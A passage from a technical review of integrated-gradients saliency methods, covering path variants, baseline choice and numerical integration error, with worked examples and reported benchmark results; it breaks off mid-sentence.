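The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of a pattern, and $\phi_i$ rises from 0 to 1 to fade the pattern in. At the recommended setting, the strongest pattern fades in between $\alpha=0$ and 0.4, a pattern half as strong between 0.3 and 0.7, and the faintest between 0.6 and 1. In photographs, the strong patterns mostly contain large shapes, and the weak ones mostly contain texture.

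Kim and colleagues compared the methods on three networks and three datasets, using the insertion score minus the deletion score. On ImageNet the results were:

| Network | IG | Guided IG | Spectral IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.159 | 0.251 | 0.342 |
| VGG16 | 0.240 | 0.281 | 0.374 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.192 | 0.303 | 0.378 |

Spectral IG beat IG and Guided IG in all nine combinations, while Guided IG beat IG in six. Spectral IG also did best in a test that removed the top-ranked pixels from CIFAR-10 images and retrained the network. With half the pixels removed, accuracy fell to about 30%, lower than with any other method.

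These results count against part of the case for Guided IG. Kapishnikov and colleagues blame the noise on paths that ignore the network, but the Spectral IG path also ignores it, since it depends only on the image and the baseline. The results also fit the idea that fine detail causes the noise, but only loosely. Kim and colleagues caution that a path can be optimal for reconstructing the image without making the attributions faithful. The method also leaves some orthogonal contributions in place. The two equally bright pixels of $F$ form a single pattern, so the path is still a straight line and the result is still $(4.5,-3.5)$.

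### Weights that stay nearly even

ERIG, from *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, works like IDGI but with weights proportional to $e^{g_i^2/\tau}$, which become more even as the temperature $\tau$ rises. This allows a bound on how much the map can change when the input changes by a small amount $\eta$. Let $L_f$ and $L_g$ be the fastest rates at which the output and the gradient can change, and let $|\Gamma|$ be the length of the path. Then

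$$\|\Delta\mathrm{ERIG}\|\le\Big(L_f+\tfrac12L_g|\Gamma|\Big)\|\eta\|\,\big(1+R(\tau)\big),\qquad R(\tau)\approx\frac{L_f^2L_g|\Gamma|}{2\tau\big(L_f+\tfrac12L_g|\Gamma|\big)}$$

The first factor covers changes in the output along the path, and $R(\tau)$ covers changes in the weights. With $L_f=L_g=1$ and $|\Gamma|=2$, $R$ is 0.17 at $\tau=3$ and 0.017 at $\tau=30$. An infinite $\tau$ would make the weights as stable as possible, but every pixel would have the same weight, so we couldn't tell which pixels matter. The rates are unknown for real networks, so the recommended $\tau=3$ comes from experiments.

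The published figures suggest that ERIG maps divide the output change almost evenly among pixels. The noise estimate for ResNet101 corresponds to a standard deviation of about $4 \times 10^{-9}$. If the output changes by 1, an even split over 224 × 224 pixels gives each pixel about $2 \times 10^{-5}$, or 5,000 times that standard deviation. For small gradients, $e^{g_i^2/\tau}$ is approximately $1+g_i^2/\tau$. An ERIG map is then a nearly constant background plus a faint pattern of squared gradients, so it ranks pixels much as IDGI does.

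This would explain the results on eleven networks, six tested on ImageNet and five on photographs of cat and dog breeds. On fidelity tests, which use only the ranking, ERIG was slightly ahead of its strongest rival on ImageNet but 0.40% behind on the pet photographs. It was far ahead on stability. One stability measure divides the relative change in the map by the relative change in the input and takes the largest result from 50 random changes, so lower is better. On ResNet101 it was 30.3 for IG, 18.7 for IDGI and 1.07 for ERIG. ERIG had the best value on ten of the eleven networks. The exception was a vision transformer on the pet photographs, where ERIG scored 26.0 and IG scored 10.2. A nearly constant map would be stable on most networks whether or not its faint pattern was correct.

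ERIG also led on localisation, by an average of 28% on ImageNet and 20% on the pets. These tests scale each map from 0 to 1, mark the pixels above a threshold and compare them with the object's outline. One measure, intersection over union, divides the area shared by the marked region and the object by the total area they cover together. On ResNet101, this ratio was 0.162 for ERIG, 0.078 for IG and 0.021 for IDGI.

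This measure is a poor test of noise, because methods can score higher by marking more pixels. IDGI marked almost nothing and still classified 63% of pixels correctly, so the objects must fill about 37% of the images. Marking every pixel would therefore score about 0.37, more than twice ERIG's result. Yang and colleagues used a measure that depends only on how pixels are ranked and found that IDGI located objects much better than IG, scoring 0.811 against 0.679 on InceptionV3.

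One variant of ERIG multiplies each weight by the sign of the derivative. On ResNet101, this raised the overlap from 0.162 to 0.251 but lowered the insertion score from 0.489 to 0.311. Marking pixels by coin flip would also reach an overlap of about a quarter and would classify 50% of pixels correctly, compared with the variant's 52%, so the improvement is no evidence that gradients cancel. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* nevertheless attributes it to derivatives that keep changing sign along the path in the background but not on the object. If that were right, irrelevant pixels would be the ones whose gradients cancel best, contrary to the argument for Guided IG.

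### Opposite remedies with similar gains

Guided IG is designed to keep large derivatives out of the map, while IDGI squares them, which gives them extra weight. Spectral IG chooses its path without using the derivatives. All three have scored higher than IG on insertion tests, so we can't use a better score to decide which explanation of the noise is right.

Each method also changes several things at once. Guided IG avoids steep gradients, but it also shows the network different images. IDGI removes the perpendicular part of each step, but it also discards the sign of each derivative and the distance each pixel moved. Any of these changes could improve a ranking even if the proposed cause is not the real one.

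More direct evidence comes from FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images assembled from known parts. Deleting one part at a time shows how much each part matters to the network, and a score of 0.5 means that a map's ranking of the parts is unrelated to these effects. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* reports scores on ResNet-50 of 0.590 for IG, 0.615 for IDGI, 0.608 for ERIG and 0.437 for Guided IG. The large improvements seen on insertion tests almost disappear here, and Guided IG does worse than chance. However, the scores apply to whole parts, so speckle within a part may average out.

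### Which axioms survive

All these methods keep completeness, and they all give the same attributions for two networks that compute the same function. They differ on other properties that IG guarantees:

| Method | A pixel the network ignores gets 0 | A pixel that equals its baseline gets 0 | Attributions add when functions add | Interchangeable pixels get equal credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
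| Guided IG | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| IDGI, straight path | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Spectral IG | Yes | No | Yes | Not always |
| ERIG, straight path | No | No | No | Yes |

Guided IG is not additive because its path depends on the function. From $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, it gives attributions of $(0.5,0.5)$ for $x_1x_2$ and $(1,0)$ for $x_1$. For their sum, it gives $(2,0)$ instead of $(1.5,0.5)$, because $x_2$ moves first, while $x_1=0$ and the gradient with respect to $x_2$ is zero.

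Yang and colleagues accept the loss of additivity in IDGI because, they argue, people explain whole networks, not sums of models. But in practice, a user can subtract the IG maps of two logits to get the IG map of their difference, and this doesn't work with IDGI. Yang and colleagues also guarantee that a feature gets credit when it alone changes the output, but only if the output only rises or only falls along the path.

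ERIG can credit a pixel that the network never uses, because $e^0$ is 1, not 0. For the score $10a/3$ with $\tau=3$, pixel $b$ gets 2.4% of the credit although it doesn't appear in the formula.

Spectral IG's difficulty lies in its intermediate images. Take a 2 × 2 image with three white pixels of value 1, a black pixel of value 0 at the bottom right, and a black baseline. The strongest pattern alone has the values 1.17 and 0.72 in the top row and 0.72 and 0.45 in the bottom row. The black pixel brightens and darkens again along the path, so it can receive credit although it starts and ends at 0. The two white pixels in the top row take different values on the way, so they can receive different credit even if the network treats them identically. Kim and colleagues prove a narrower symmetry: if rotating the image by 90 degrees or reflecting it never changes the network's output, the map rotates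 or reflects with the image.

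## Choice of baseline

The user of integrated gradients (IG) has to supply a baseline, and the map depends on it in two ways. Write $\bar g_i$ for the average derivative of pixel $i$ along the path from baseline $x'$ to input $x$. The attribution is then

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\,\bar g_i$$

The factor $x_i-x'_i$ is the multiplier. The baseline also sets where the path starts, and therefore which images supply the gradients in $\bar g_i$.

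A linear function isolates the effect of the multiplier (input minus baseline), because its gradient is the same everywhere. Let $F=a+b+c$, where the three pixels are black, grey and white, with values $(0,0.5,1)$. The gradient map is $(1,1,1)$. IG gives $(0,0.5,1)$ with a black baseline and $(-1,-0.5,0)$ with a white one. The IG maps sum to 1.5 and −1.5, as completeness requires, but they rank the pixels in opposite orders by absolute value. The function has no curvature or saturation, and a finite sum computes its integral exactly, so the multiplier alone causes the difference.

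When the function is curved, the choice of baseline affects the average derivatives along the path. For $F=x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, a black baseline gives attributions of $(0.5,0.5)$. Raising only the first pixel's baseline from 0 to 0.5 changes them to $(0.25,0.75)$. The second pixel still differs from its baseline by 1, but its average derivative rises from 0.5 to 0.75 because the first pixel is brighter along the path.

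In a real network, the baseline also determines how far the path strays from the training data. Sarpong and Commey contrast a zero baseline with a blurred copy of the input, which can keep the path closer to images like those in the training set.

### What the multiplier does to a map

A pixel's attribution is multiplied by the difference between the pixel and its baseline, so a pixel that equals its baseline gets zero attribution, however strongly the network responds to it. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show this with a photograph of a killer whale, whose black skin gets no attribution under a black baseline. In their medical example, a model may correctly treat very low blood sugar as dangerous, but with a baseline of zero, a blood sugar value of zero gets no attribution.

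The baseline represents the absence of signal, and a missing feature should get no credit. Sundararajan and colleagues ask for a baseline with a near-zero score and no content of its own. They warn against adversarial images, which can have a near-zero score but leave artefacts in the map. They accept that random noise would also qualify, but prefer black because it may show edges more cleanly. A black baseline is a problem, however, when the object itself is black.

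The multiplier also copies the photograph's texture into the map. For two neighbouring pixels with multipliers $d_i$ and $d_j$,

$$\mathrm{IG}_i-\mathrm{IG}_j=d_i\,(\bar g_i-\bar g_j)+\bar g_j\,(d_i-d_j)$$

The last term is the copied texture. If both average derivatives are 2 and the pixels have brightness 0.3 and 0.7, a black baseline gives attributions of 0.6 and 1.4, while a white one gives −1.4 and −0.6. The difference is 0.8 in both cases, and no single-colour baseline can remove it as long as the average derivatives stay the same.

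The other term carries the speckle of the gradients and depends strongly on the baseline's colour. Suppose two neighbouring pixels of brightness 0.9 have average derivatives of 5 and −5 for either baseline. A black baseline gives attributions of 4.5 and −4.5, while a white one gives −0.5 and 0.5. A black baseline therefore emphasises gradient speckle in bright regions and hides it in dark ones, so a clean dark background is no evidence that the network ignores the background.

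### Two identical networks with different maps

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested this dependence in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same digits shifted to values from −1 to 0, changing only the first-layer biases to cancel the shift. The two networks have the same weights, outputs and gradients. Kindermans and colleagues argue that their saliency maps should match too, a requirement they call input invariance.

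The gradient maps matched, but the IG maps with a zero baseline did not, because zero means black in the original encoding and white in the shifted one. For the three-pixel function, the shifted input is $(-1,-0.5,0)$ and the function becomes $a+b+c+3$, so a zero baseline gives attributions of $(-1,-0.5,0)$, the same as the white baseline above. The IG maps agreed again when the baseline was the darkest value in each dataset. The same problem arises in ordinary image software, where zero means average grey if preprocessing has subtracted the average colour.

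Kindermans and colleagues then added a checkered pattern to every image and again cancelled it inside the network. This time the checks appeared in the map for every IG baseline they tried. In a two-pixel version, the function $a+b$ at $(0.5,0.5)$ has attributions $(0.5,0.5)$ with a black baseline. Adding 1 to the first pixel of every image and subtracting 1 from the function changes the attributions to $(1.5,0.5)$. The contrast between the pixels comes entirely from the added pattern. Adding the pattern to the baseline too would remove this contrast, but the user would have to know the pattern was there.

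### Alternatives to a single colour

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several baselines on Inception V4, a convolutional network for ImageNet. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, they behave as follows:

| Baseline | Value at each pixel | Pixels with a multiplier near zero |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | Black pixels |
| Maximum distance | 0 or 1, whichever is farther from the pixel | None |
| Blurred | Weighted average of the pixel and its surroundings | Pixels that match their surroundings |
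| Uniform | Random value from 0 to 1 | Chance matches |
| Gaussian | The pixel's own value plus random noise | Pixels where the noise is small |

The maximum-distance baseline removes the blindness to pixels that match the baseline, since every multiplier is at least 0.5 in size. Sturmfels and colleagues object that this baseline contains a lot of information about the original image, so it hardly represents missing information. It can also create speckle by itself. A pixel of brightness 0.49 has a baseline of 1 and a multiplier of 0.49 − 1 = −0.51, while its neighbour at 0.51 has a baseline of 0 and a multiplier of 0.51. In a linear model that weights both equally, these nearly identical pixels get attributions of opposite sign.

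A blurred copy of the photograph is a natural baseline because blurring removes information, but the multiplier, the photograph minus its blurred copy, then consists of fine detail. Suppose a row of pixels has values 0.5, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and is blurred by averaging each pixel with its two neighbours. In a linear model that gives every pixel a weight of 1, the three middle attributions are −0.13, 0.27 and −0.13. Sturmfels and colleagues acknowledge this bias towards high-frequency information.

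A single random baseline adds noise to the saliency map. Suppose a region of the image has a constant grey value of 0.5 and every derivative is 2. If each baseline pixel is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the attributions scatter between −1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.58. Averaging the maps from 500 random baselines reduces the standard deviation to about 0.026. The averaged attributions approach zero because 0.5 is also the mean of the baseline distribution.

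Sturmfels and colleagues note that averaging over Gaussian baselines resembles SmoothGrad, which also evaluates gradients at noisy copies of the image. They suggest that independent noise makes maps smoother because it breaks the correlation between neighbouring pixels, so the network can't rely on just one pixel of a similar group. But the two averages measure different things. If $F$ is smooth and nothing truncates the noise, integration by parts gives an average attribution of

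$$-\sigma^2\,\mathbb E\!\left[(1-\alpha)\,\frac{\partial^2F}{\partial x_i^2}\big(x+(1-\alpha)\varepsilon\big)\right]$$

This depends on each pixel's second derivative, whereas SmoothGrad averages first derivatives. For $a+b+c$, SmoothGrad gives $(1,1,1)$ and the Gaussian baseline gives $(0,0,0)$.

### Expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, use the training data as the source of baselines. Their method, expected gradients, averages IG over baselines $x'$ from the data distribution $D$:

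$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb E_{x'\sim D,\ \alpha\sim U(0,1)}\!\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\right]$$

Each sample needs only one training image, one random position on the path and one gradient. The attributions sum to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the data. Sturmfels and colleagues found that the average converges more slowly than ordinary IG with the same number of samples, because it covers both images and positions.

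Erion and colleagues present multiple references as a solution to the neglect of black pixels. This usually works for black pixels, but in a linear model, pixels of the average baseline colour get zero attribution instead. If half the baselines are black (0) and half are white (1), the attributions for $a+b+c$ at $(0,0.5,1)$ are $(-0.5,0,0.5)$, so the grey pixel gets zero. A curved function can give a grey pixel nonzero attribution. For $F=(x-0.5)^2$ at $x=0.5$, a grey baseline gives 0, but a black and a white baseline each give −0.25, and so does their average.

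Expected gradients beat IG on 17 of 18 benchmarks with synthetic data. The margins were small, for example 3.731 against 3.667 on a test where random attributions scored 0.033. Erion and colleagues report a p-value of 0.00007, but this assumes that the 18 scores are independent, and the benchmarks are closely related. The data were not images, so the result is only weak evidence about speckle.

### What the ablation tests could decide

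Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines on 1,000 correctly classified photographs by replacing the top-ranked pixels with either an average value or a blurred one. They judged a ranking better if the logit fell faster. Baselines drawn from training images or uniform noise did better than most. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring, which suggests that the result depends partly on whether the test and the baseline represent missing pixels in the same way.

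A second test removed a box around each map's centre of mass. All baselines scored about the same, and only slightly better than a random map. This is perhaps because the objects in these photographs are usually near the centre.

The tests therefore give some evidence against a plain black baseline, but they don't show which baseline is best, and Sturmfels and colleagues reached no conclusion on that question. The tests used 500 samples for every method, although constant baselines need fewer to converge, and tried only one setting each for the blurred and Gaussian baselines.

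They also show why looking at the maps can't settle the choice of baseline. In one altered set of handwritten digits, the brightness of the top left corner encodes the label. Removing the corner confirmed that a trained network relied on it. Expected gradients correctly marked the corner, while an edge detector traced the digit and produced the more convincing picture. In another version, noise scattered across the whole image encodes the label. If a network uses those scattered pixels, a map full of scattered dots can be correct, yet the map of an accurate network looks just like that of an untrained one.

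### Blur IG

*Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) raises a different concern, that images on the path can contain features absent from the photograph. For example, if three grey pixels have value 0.5 and the random baseline is $(0.1,0.9,0.3)$, the values halfway along the path are $(0.3,0.7,0.4)$, with a bright spot in the middle. If the network reacts to the spot, the map gives credit to a feature that the photograph doesn't have.

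Their method, Blur IG, starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. If $L_\alpha$ is the image after a Gaussian blur of scale $\alpha$, then

$$\mathrm{BlurIG}_i=\int_{\infty}^{0}\frac{\partial F}{\partial L_i}(L_\alpha)\,\frac{\partial L_{\alpha,i}}{\partial\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

The justification for blurring comes from scale-space theory, which studies how images change under smoothing. Its causality axiom requires that, as the blur increases, no bright peak gets brighter and no dark dip gets darker. Under some further conditions, such as treating all directions alike, only Gaussian blur satisfies this axiom. Fading to black creates no new peaks or dips but can make existing dips darker, while fading to noise can create new peaks and dips.

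In a photograph of a starfish, IG with a random baseline marked areas outside the animal, which Xu and colleagues attribute to features created along the path from baseline to image. For a container that the network labelled "eggnog", only Blur IG marked the packaging label. Xu and colleagues then tested similar containers without the label, and the network classified them as "water jug". This test is better evidence than a clean-looking saliency map, although it concerns a single example.

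Blur IG still has an endpoint, although Xu and colleagues say it needs no baseline, because the user must choose a maximum blur strong enough to remove all information. If that blur turns the three pixels of $a+b+c$ into their average, Blur IG gives $(-0.5,0,0.5)$, the same attributions as IG with a grey baseline.

The blur also replaces the multiplier with an edge detector. The derivative of $L_\alpha$ with respect to $\alpha$ is a quarter of the Laplacian of $L_\alpha$, which measures how much each pixel differs from its surroundings and is zero wherever brightness is constant. Blur IG can mark black pixels, but it tends to leave the interior of evenly coloured regions empty. Kim and colleagues, who proposed Spectral IG, found that object boundaries dominate Blur IG's maps.

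### How much the baseline changes the score

The same paper on Spectral IG includes one of the clearest recent measurements of baseline sensitivity. It gives the insertion score minus the deletion score for 500 ImageNet images and ResNet18, where higher is better:

| Method | Zero baseline | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
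| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Replacing the zero baseline with a blurred copy of the input nearly doubles the score of ordinary IG and closes 78% of its gap to Spectral IG with a zero baseline. When all three methods use blurred copies, they score almost the same, with Guided IG slightly below ordinary IG. Much of the apparent benefit of a better path could therefore come from compensating for a poor baseline.

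Blur IG's advantage may have the same source. In the main ImageNet comparison on this network, it scored 0.312, about twice as high as IG with a zero baseline. A straight path from a blurred copy of the image scored 0.304, so the blurred starting point seems to matter more than the gradual sharpening. However, insertion tests that begin with a blurred image may favour both methods, and these scores don't measure speckle.

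### Canonical IG and neutral predictions

Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, starts from the user's question of why the model gives this prediction rather than a neutral one. For a classifier, the neutral prediction is the average of the model's class probabilities over the data. With ten equally common digits, that is about 10% for each digit.

Many different images can produce the same neutral prediction $f_0$, so the method averages over them:

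$$A(x)=\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{IG}(x;X_0)\ \big|\ f(X_0)=f_0\big]$$

Few real images are exactly neutral, so Hentschel weights training images less the further their logits are from the neutral ones, then adjusts the weights so that the weighted average is exactly neutral.

A small regression shows how this differs from other baselines. Let $f=(x_1-1)^2+x_2$, where both features are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. The average prediction is 2, but the prediction at the average input $(0,0)$ is 1. At the input $(3,1)$ the output is 5, and the attributions are:

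- $(3,1)$ with the average input as baseline, which sums to 4.
- $(2,1)$ with expected gradients, which sums to 3.
- $(2.44,0.56)$ with Canonical IG, which also sums to 3.

Hentschel says that using the average input as the baseline explains the wrong difference in output, because it measures from an output of 1 instead of the neutral output of 2. Expected gradients explain the right difference but divide it among the features differently from Canonical IG, because most of their baselines are not neutral. Both criticisms depend on treating Canonical IG as the target.

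The choice of baselines also affects sampling noise. In this regression, the variance of attributions across baselines is 3.83 times as large for expected gradients as for neutral baselines, so expected gradients need 3.83 times as many samples for the same precision. On 8 × 8 images of digits, the median ratio is only 1.08.

Hentschel also compared importance maps for the digits, averaging each pixel's absolute attribution over 540 test images. The map from canonical IG had a correlation of 0.990 with the map from the mean-image baseline, 0.989 with the one from expected gradients and 0.754 with the one from a black baseline. The differences were larger on individual images, where canonical IG and expected gradients ranked the same pixel highest only about 55% of the time.

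It is unclear how well this carries over to ImageNet. Hentschel notes that the weighting becomes less selective as the number of outputs grows, and with 1,000 classes, few photographs may be close to neutral on all of them.

### Baselines along the path

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, by Kamalov and colleagues, averages over baselines too, but takes them from the straight line between an initial baseline and the input. IG from a point a fraction $s$ of the way along collects the same gradients as before, starting at $s$:

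$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x;b_s)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_s^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

A gradient at position $\alpha$ therefore counts for every baseline that lies before it. If $G(\alpha)$ is the fraction of baselines up to $\alpha$, the average is

$$\mathrm{PSIG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1G(\alpha)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

Sampling baselines along the path is the same as weighting the path, with weight $\alpha$ when the baselines are evenly spread. The attributions sum to the output at the input minus the average output at the sampled baselines.

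The claim that this reduces noise variance to a third makes the strong assumption that the gradient is a smooth signal plus random noise that is uncorrelated between any two points, however close. The variance is then multiplied by $\int_0^1\alpha^2\,d\alpha=1/3$. But Kapishnikov and colleagues found that gradients along a path tend to correlate. If the noise were perfectly correlated, the factor would be $\big(\int_0^1\alpha\,d\alpha\big)^2=1/4$. The noise amplitude would then halve, but so would a constant signal, and the map would be no clearer.

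Kamalov and colleagues added independent random numbers to the gradients of three functions of three variables, and measured variance ratios between 0.334 and 0.339. These experiments confirm the arithmetic, but they don't test the assumption that gradients in a trained network behave this way.

The method still depends on the initial baseline. All the sampled baselines lie in the same direction from the input as the initial one, so a pixel that has the same value in the input and the initial baseline still gets zero attribution. For $a+b+c$, a black initial baseline gives attributions of $(0,0.25,0.5)$, and a white one gives $(-0.5,-0.25,0)$.

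### Baselines that depend on the class

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) places the baseline on the decision boundary, where a two-class network gives each class a probability of 0.5. It recommends the closest boundary point that still resembles the data. A path from a more distant point may cross the boundary several times and mix gradients from separate stretches of the path.

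With the closest point, the multiplier is parallel to the gradient at the boundary, which tends to make all attributions positive. For a linear score $F=w\cdot x+b$ with its boundary at zero, the result is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=F(x)\,\frac{w_i^2}{\|w\|^2}$$

The multiplier no longer contains the photograph's texture, but the sign of the weight is also lost. IDGI uses the same shares. In image networks, the closest boundary point may be an adversarial example, which Sundararajan and colleagues warned against using as a baseline. Requiring the baseline to resemble the data is meant to prevent this, but Morasso and colleagues tested the idea only on synthetic data, including simulated brain images.

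*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) works with microscope slides of tissue and takes the baseline for a tumour slide from slides without tumours. The paper argues that a zero vector may have an unintended meaning in the network's internal representation, while an average slide is biased towards the more common class. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) uses several baselines and weights each by a fitness score, whereas expected gradients weights them equally.

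### Noise, bias or a different question

Random baselines give the strongest reason to call the baseline's effect noise. The speckle they add to a map changes with every draw and fades when maps from many draws are averaged, so it can't be a property of the network. A black baseline may add something similar if the path starts among images where the network's gradients are arbitrary, but averaging over the same path wouldn't remove it.

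Others see the baseline's effect as a bias, an error that stays the same however many steps or samples the user adds. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) calls the effect of constant baselines a bias and recommends averaging over several baselines to neutralise it. The best evidence for this view comes from Kindermans and colleagues, whose two networks differ only in how they encode brightness. If a black baseline always left a dark lesion blank, a doctor looking for the lesion would also have good reason to call the effect a bias.

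But a bias is a departure from a correct value, and $a+b+c$ has no single correct map. The map $(0,0.5,1)$ exactly explains why the score is higher than for a black image, and $(-1,-0.5,0)$ exactly explains why it is lower than for a white one. Hentschel therefore says that using a black baseline on the digits means answering a different question than with the other baselines. Someone who asks why a bank refused a loan may want a comparison with accepted applications, while someone else may want a comparison with the average applicant.

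This view also explains the two encodings, since a zero baseline compares the input with black in one network and with white in the other. It is less helpful to a user who accepted the software's default without deciding what comparison to make. *FRInGe* (2026) warns that different baselines can give qualitatively different explanations, and readers can't tell which comparison a map makes if its baseline isn't stated.

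Redrawing the baselines helps separate sampling noise from the effect of the baseline distribution. Changes in the attributions between draws from the same distribution are sampling noise. The attributions that remain after averaging over draws depend on the distribution, and they are biased only if that distribution doesn't match the comparison the user wanted.

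## Numerical integration error

Even with a fixed baseline, integrated gradients (IG) has an error that depends on how much computation the user can afford. Software can't evaluate the gradient at every point of the integration path, so it replaces the integral with a weighted sum over a limited number of points:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\sum_k w_k\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha_k(x-x')\big)$$

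A quadrature rule specifies the positions $\alpha_k$ and the weights $w_k$. The quadrature error is the difference between the resulting weighted sum and the exact integral. It shrinks as the number of points grows, so we can add points to test how much of the noise it causes.

### Quadrature rules

Four common rules divide the path into $m$ equal steps:

- The left sum uses the gradient at the start of each step.
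- The right sum uses the gradient at the end of each step. This is the rule in the original 2017 paper on IG.
- The midpoint rule uses the gradient halfway through each step.
- The trapezoidal rule averages the gradients at the start and end of each step, so it needs $m+1$ gradients.

Gauss-Legendre quadrature spaces its points unevenly and usually gives them unequal weights. With $m$ points, it integrates every polynomial up to degree $2m-1$ exactly. Two points, at $\alpha=0.211$ and $0.789$ with equal weights, therefore integrate any cubic exactly.

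The table shows these rules applied to two functions of one pixel. The smooth function is $x^4$, with baseline 0 and input 1. The kinked function is $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, with baseline 0 and input 2. The exact attribution is 1 in both cases. For Gauss-Legendre, the number of steps is the number of points.

| Rule | $x^4$, 5 steps | $x^4$, 50 steps | $f$, 5 steps | $f$, 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
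| Left | 0.64 | 0.9604 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Right | 1.44 | 1.0404 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| Midpoint | 0.98 | 0.9998 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Trapezoidal | 1.04 | 1.0004 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Gauss-Legendre | 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 1 |

For $f$, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. A left sum with five steps samples it at $\alpha=0$, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which gives 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.6, and multiplying by the pixel's change of 2 gives 1.2. Five trapezoidal steps happen to give the exact value, 1, because the kink lies in the middle of a step. More steps can make the result less accurate. With six trapezoidal steps, a sample lands on the kink, where software usually sets the derivative of ReLU to zero, and the result falls to 0.83.

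For smooth functions, the error of the left and right sums shrinks in proportion to $1/m$. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) gives a bound for the right sum. If the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the error in the summed attributions is at most

$$\frac{L\,\|x-x'\|^2}{2m}$$

For the product $x_1x_2$ at $(2,1)$ with a zero baseline, $L=1$ and the squared distance is 5, so the error of a ten-step approximation is at most 0.25. The actual error is 0.2.

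The midpoint and trapezoidal errors shrink in proportion to $1/m^2$ when the function is smooth enough. As *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) points out, the midpoint rule achieves this with no more gradients than a left or right sum. Gauss-Legendre can do far better still. *Open Source Implementations of Numerical Algorithms for Computing the Complete Elliptic Integral* (2022) gives its error formula, which for a path from 0 to 1 becomes

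$$\frac{(m!)^4}{(2m+1)\,[(2m)!]^3}\;h^{(2m)}(\xi)$$

where $h$ is the function under the integral and $\xi$ is some point on the path. With five points, the factor in front is about $4\times10^{-13}$, but it multiplies the tenth derivative. For a wave $\cos(10\alpha)$, the error is at most 0.004. For $\cos(1000\alpha)$, the bound is $4\times10^{17}$, which guarantees nothing.

In a ReLU network, the gradient being integrated jumps at every kink. If it jumps by $J$ at one point, a left or right sum can be wrong by $J/m$ and a midpoint or trapezoidal sum by $J/(2m)$. Gauss-Legendre loses its main advantage, faster convergence, because its error also shrinks only in proportion to $1/m$.

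### How a coarse sum creates speckle

Too few steps can create speckle when the gradient oscillates too quickly for the steps to sample it accurately. The score $S(x)=2x+0.01\sin(1000x)$ has a steady slope of 2 and a tiny ripple. Suppose two neighbouring pixels, with grey levels of 240 and 242 out of 255, each contribute $S(x)$ to the output. With a black baseline, the exact attributions are both about 1.9. A left sum with 50 steps gives 8.9 and 2.3.

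For grey level 240, each step covers almost exactly three full waves of the ripple, so most samples fall near a crest of the derivative. For grey level 242, the samples fall at points throughout the wave, so they mostly cancel. With 200 steps, both attributions are within 0.07 of their exact values. In this example, the contrast between the pixels comes from the numerical sum, not from the network.

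### Software defaults

According to Captum's *Integrated Gradients* documentation, this PyTorch attribution library uses Gauss-Legendre with 50 steps by default and returns the completeness gap only if the user asks for it. The stated reason for the default is that this rule approximates the integral fastest, which is a safe claim for smooth functions but not for kinked ones. Seldon's *Integrated Gradients* also lists Gauss-Legendre as the default in the Alibi library.

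Other software uses the trapezoidal rule. Xplique's *Integrated Gradients* uses it instead of the left sum for accuracy. A TensorFlow tutorial defaults to 50 steps but uses 240 for its example photo of a fireboat, and it warns that an accurate result can take thousands.

Implementation details can add further error. In Seldon's *Source code for alibi.utils.approximation_methods*, which Seldon copied from Captum, the trapezoidal option places $n$ points from one end of the path to the other, with a weight of $1/n$ for the inner points and $1/(2n)$ for the two endpoints. Because $n$ points have only $n-1$ steps between them, the weights sum to $(n-1)/n$ instead of 1. With $n=50$, every attribution is 2% smaller than under the true trapezoidal rule, even for a linear function. The whole map shrinks by the same factor, so this error leaves a completeness gap but adds no speckle.

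### What the completeness gap measures

Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to add steps until the attributions sum to the change in output, within about 5%. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, prove what this check measures. The computed attributions add up to a weighted sum of $g'(\alpha)$, the slope of the output along the path:

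$$\sum_i\widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i=\sum_k w_k\,g'(\alpha_k)$$

The exact integral of $g'$ is the change in output, so the completeness gap equals the quadrature error for the single function $g'$. The proof assumes that $F$ is continuously differentiable, but isolated kinks affect this result no more than they affect completeness.

Users want to know the errors of individual pixels, and those can cancel in the sum. If pixel $i$ has error $e_i$, then

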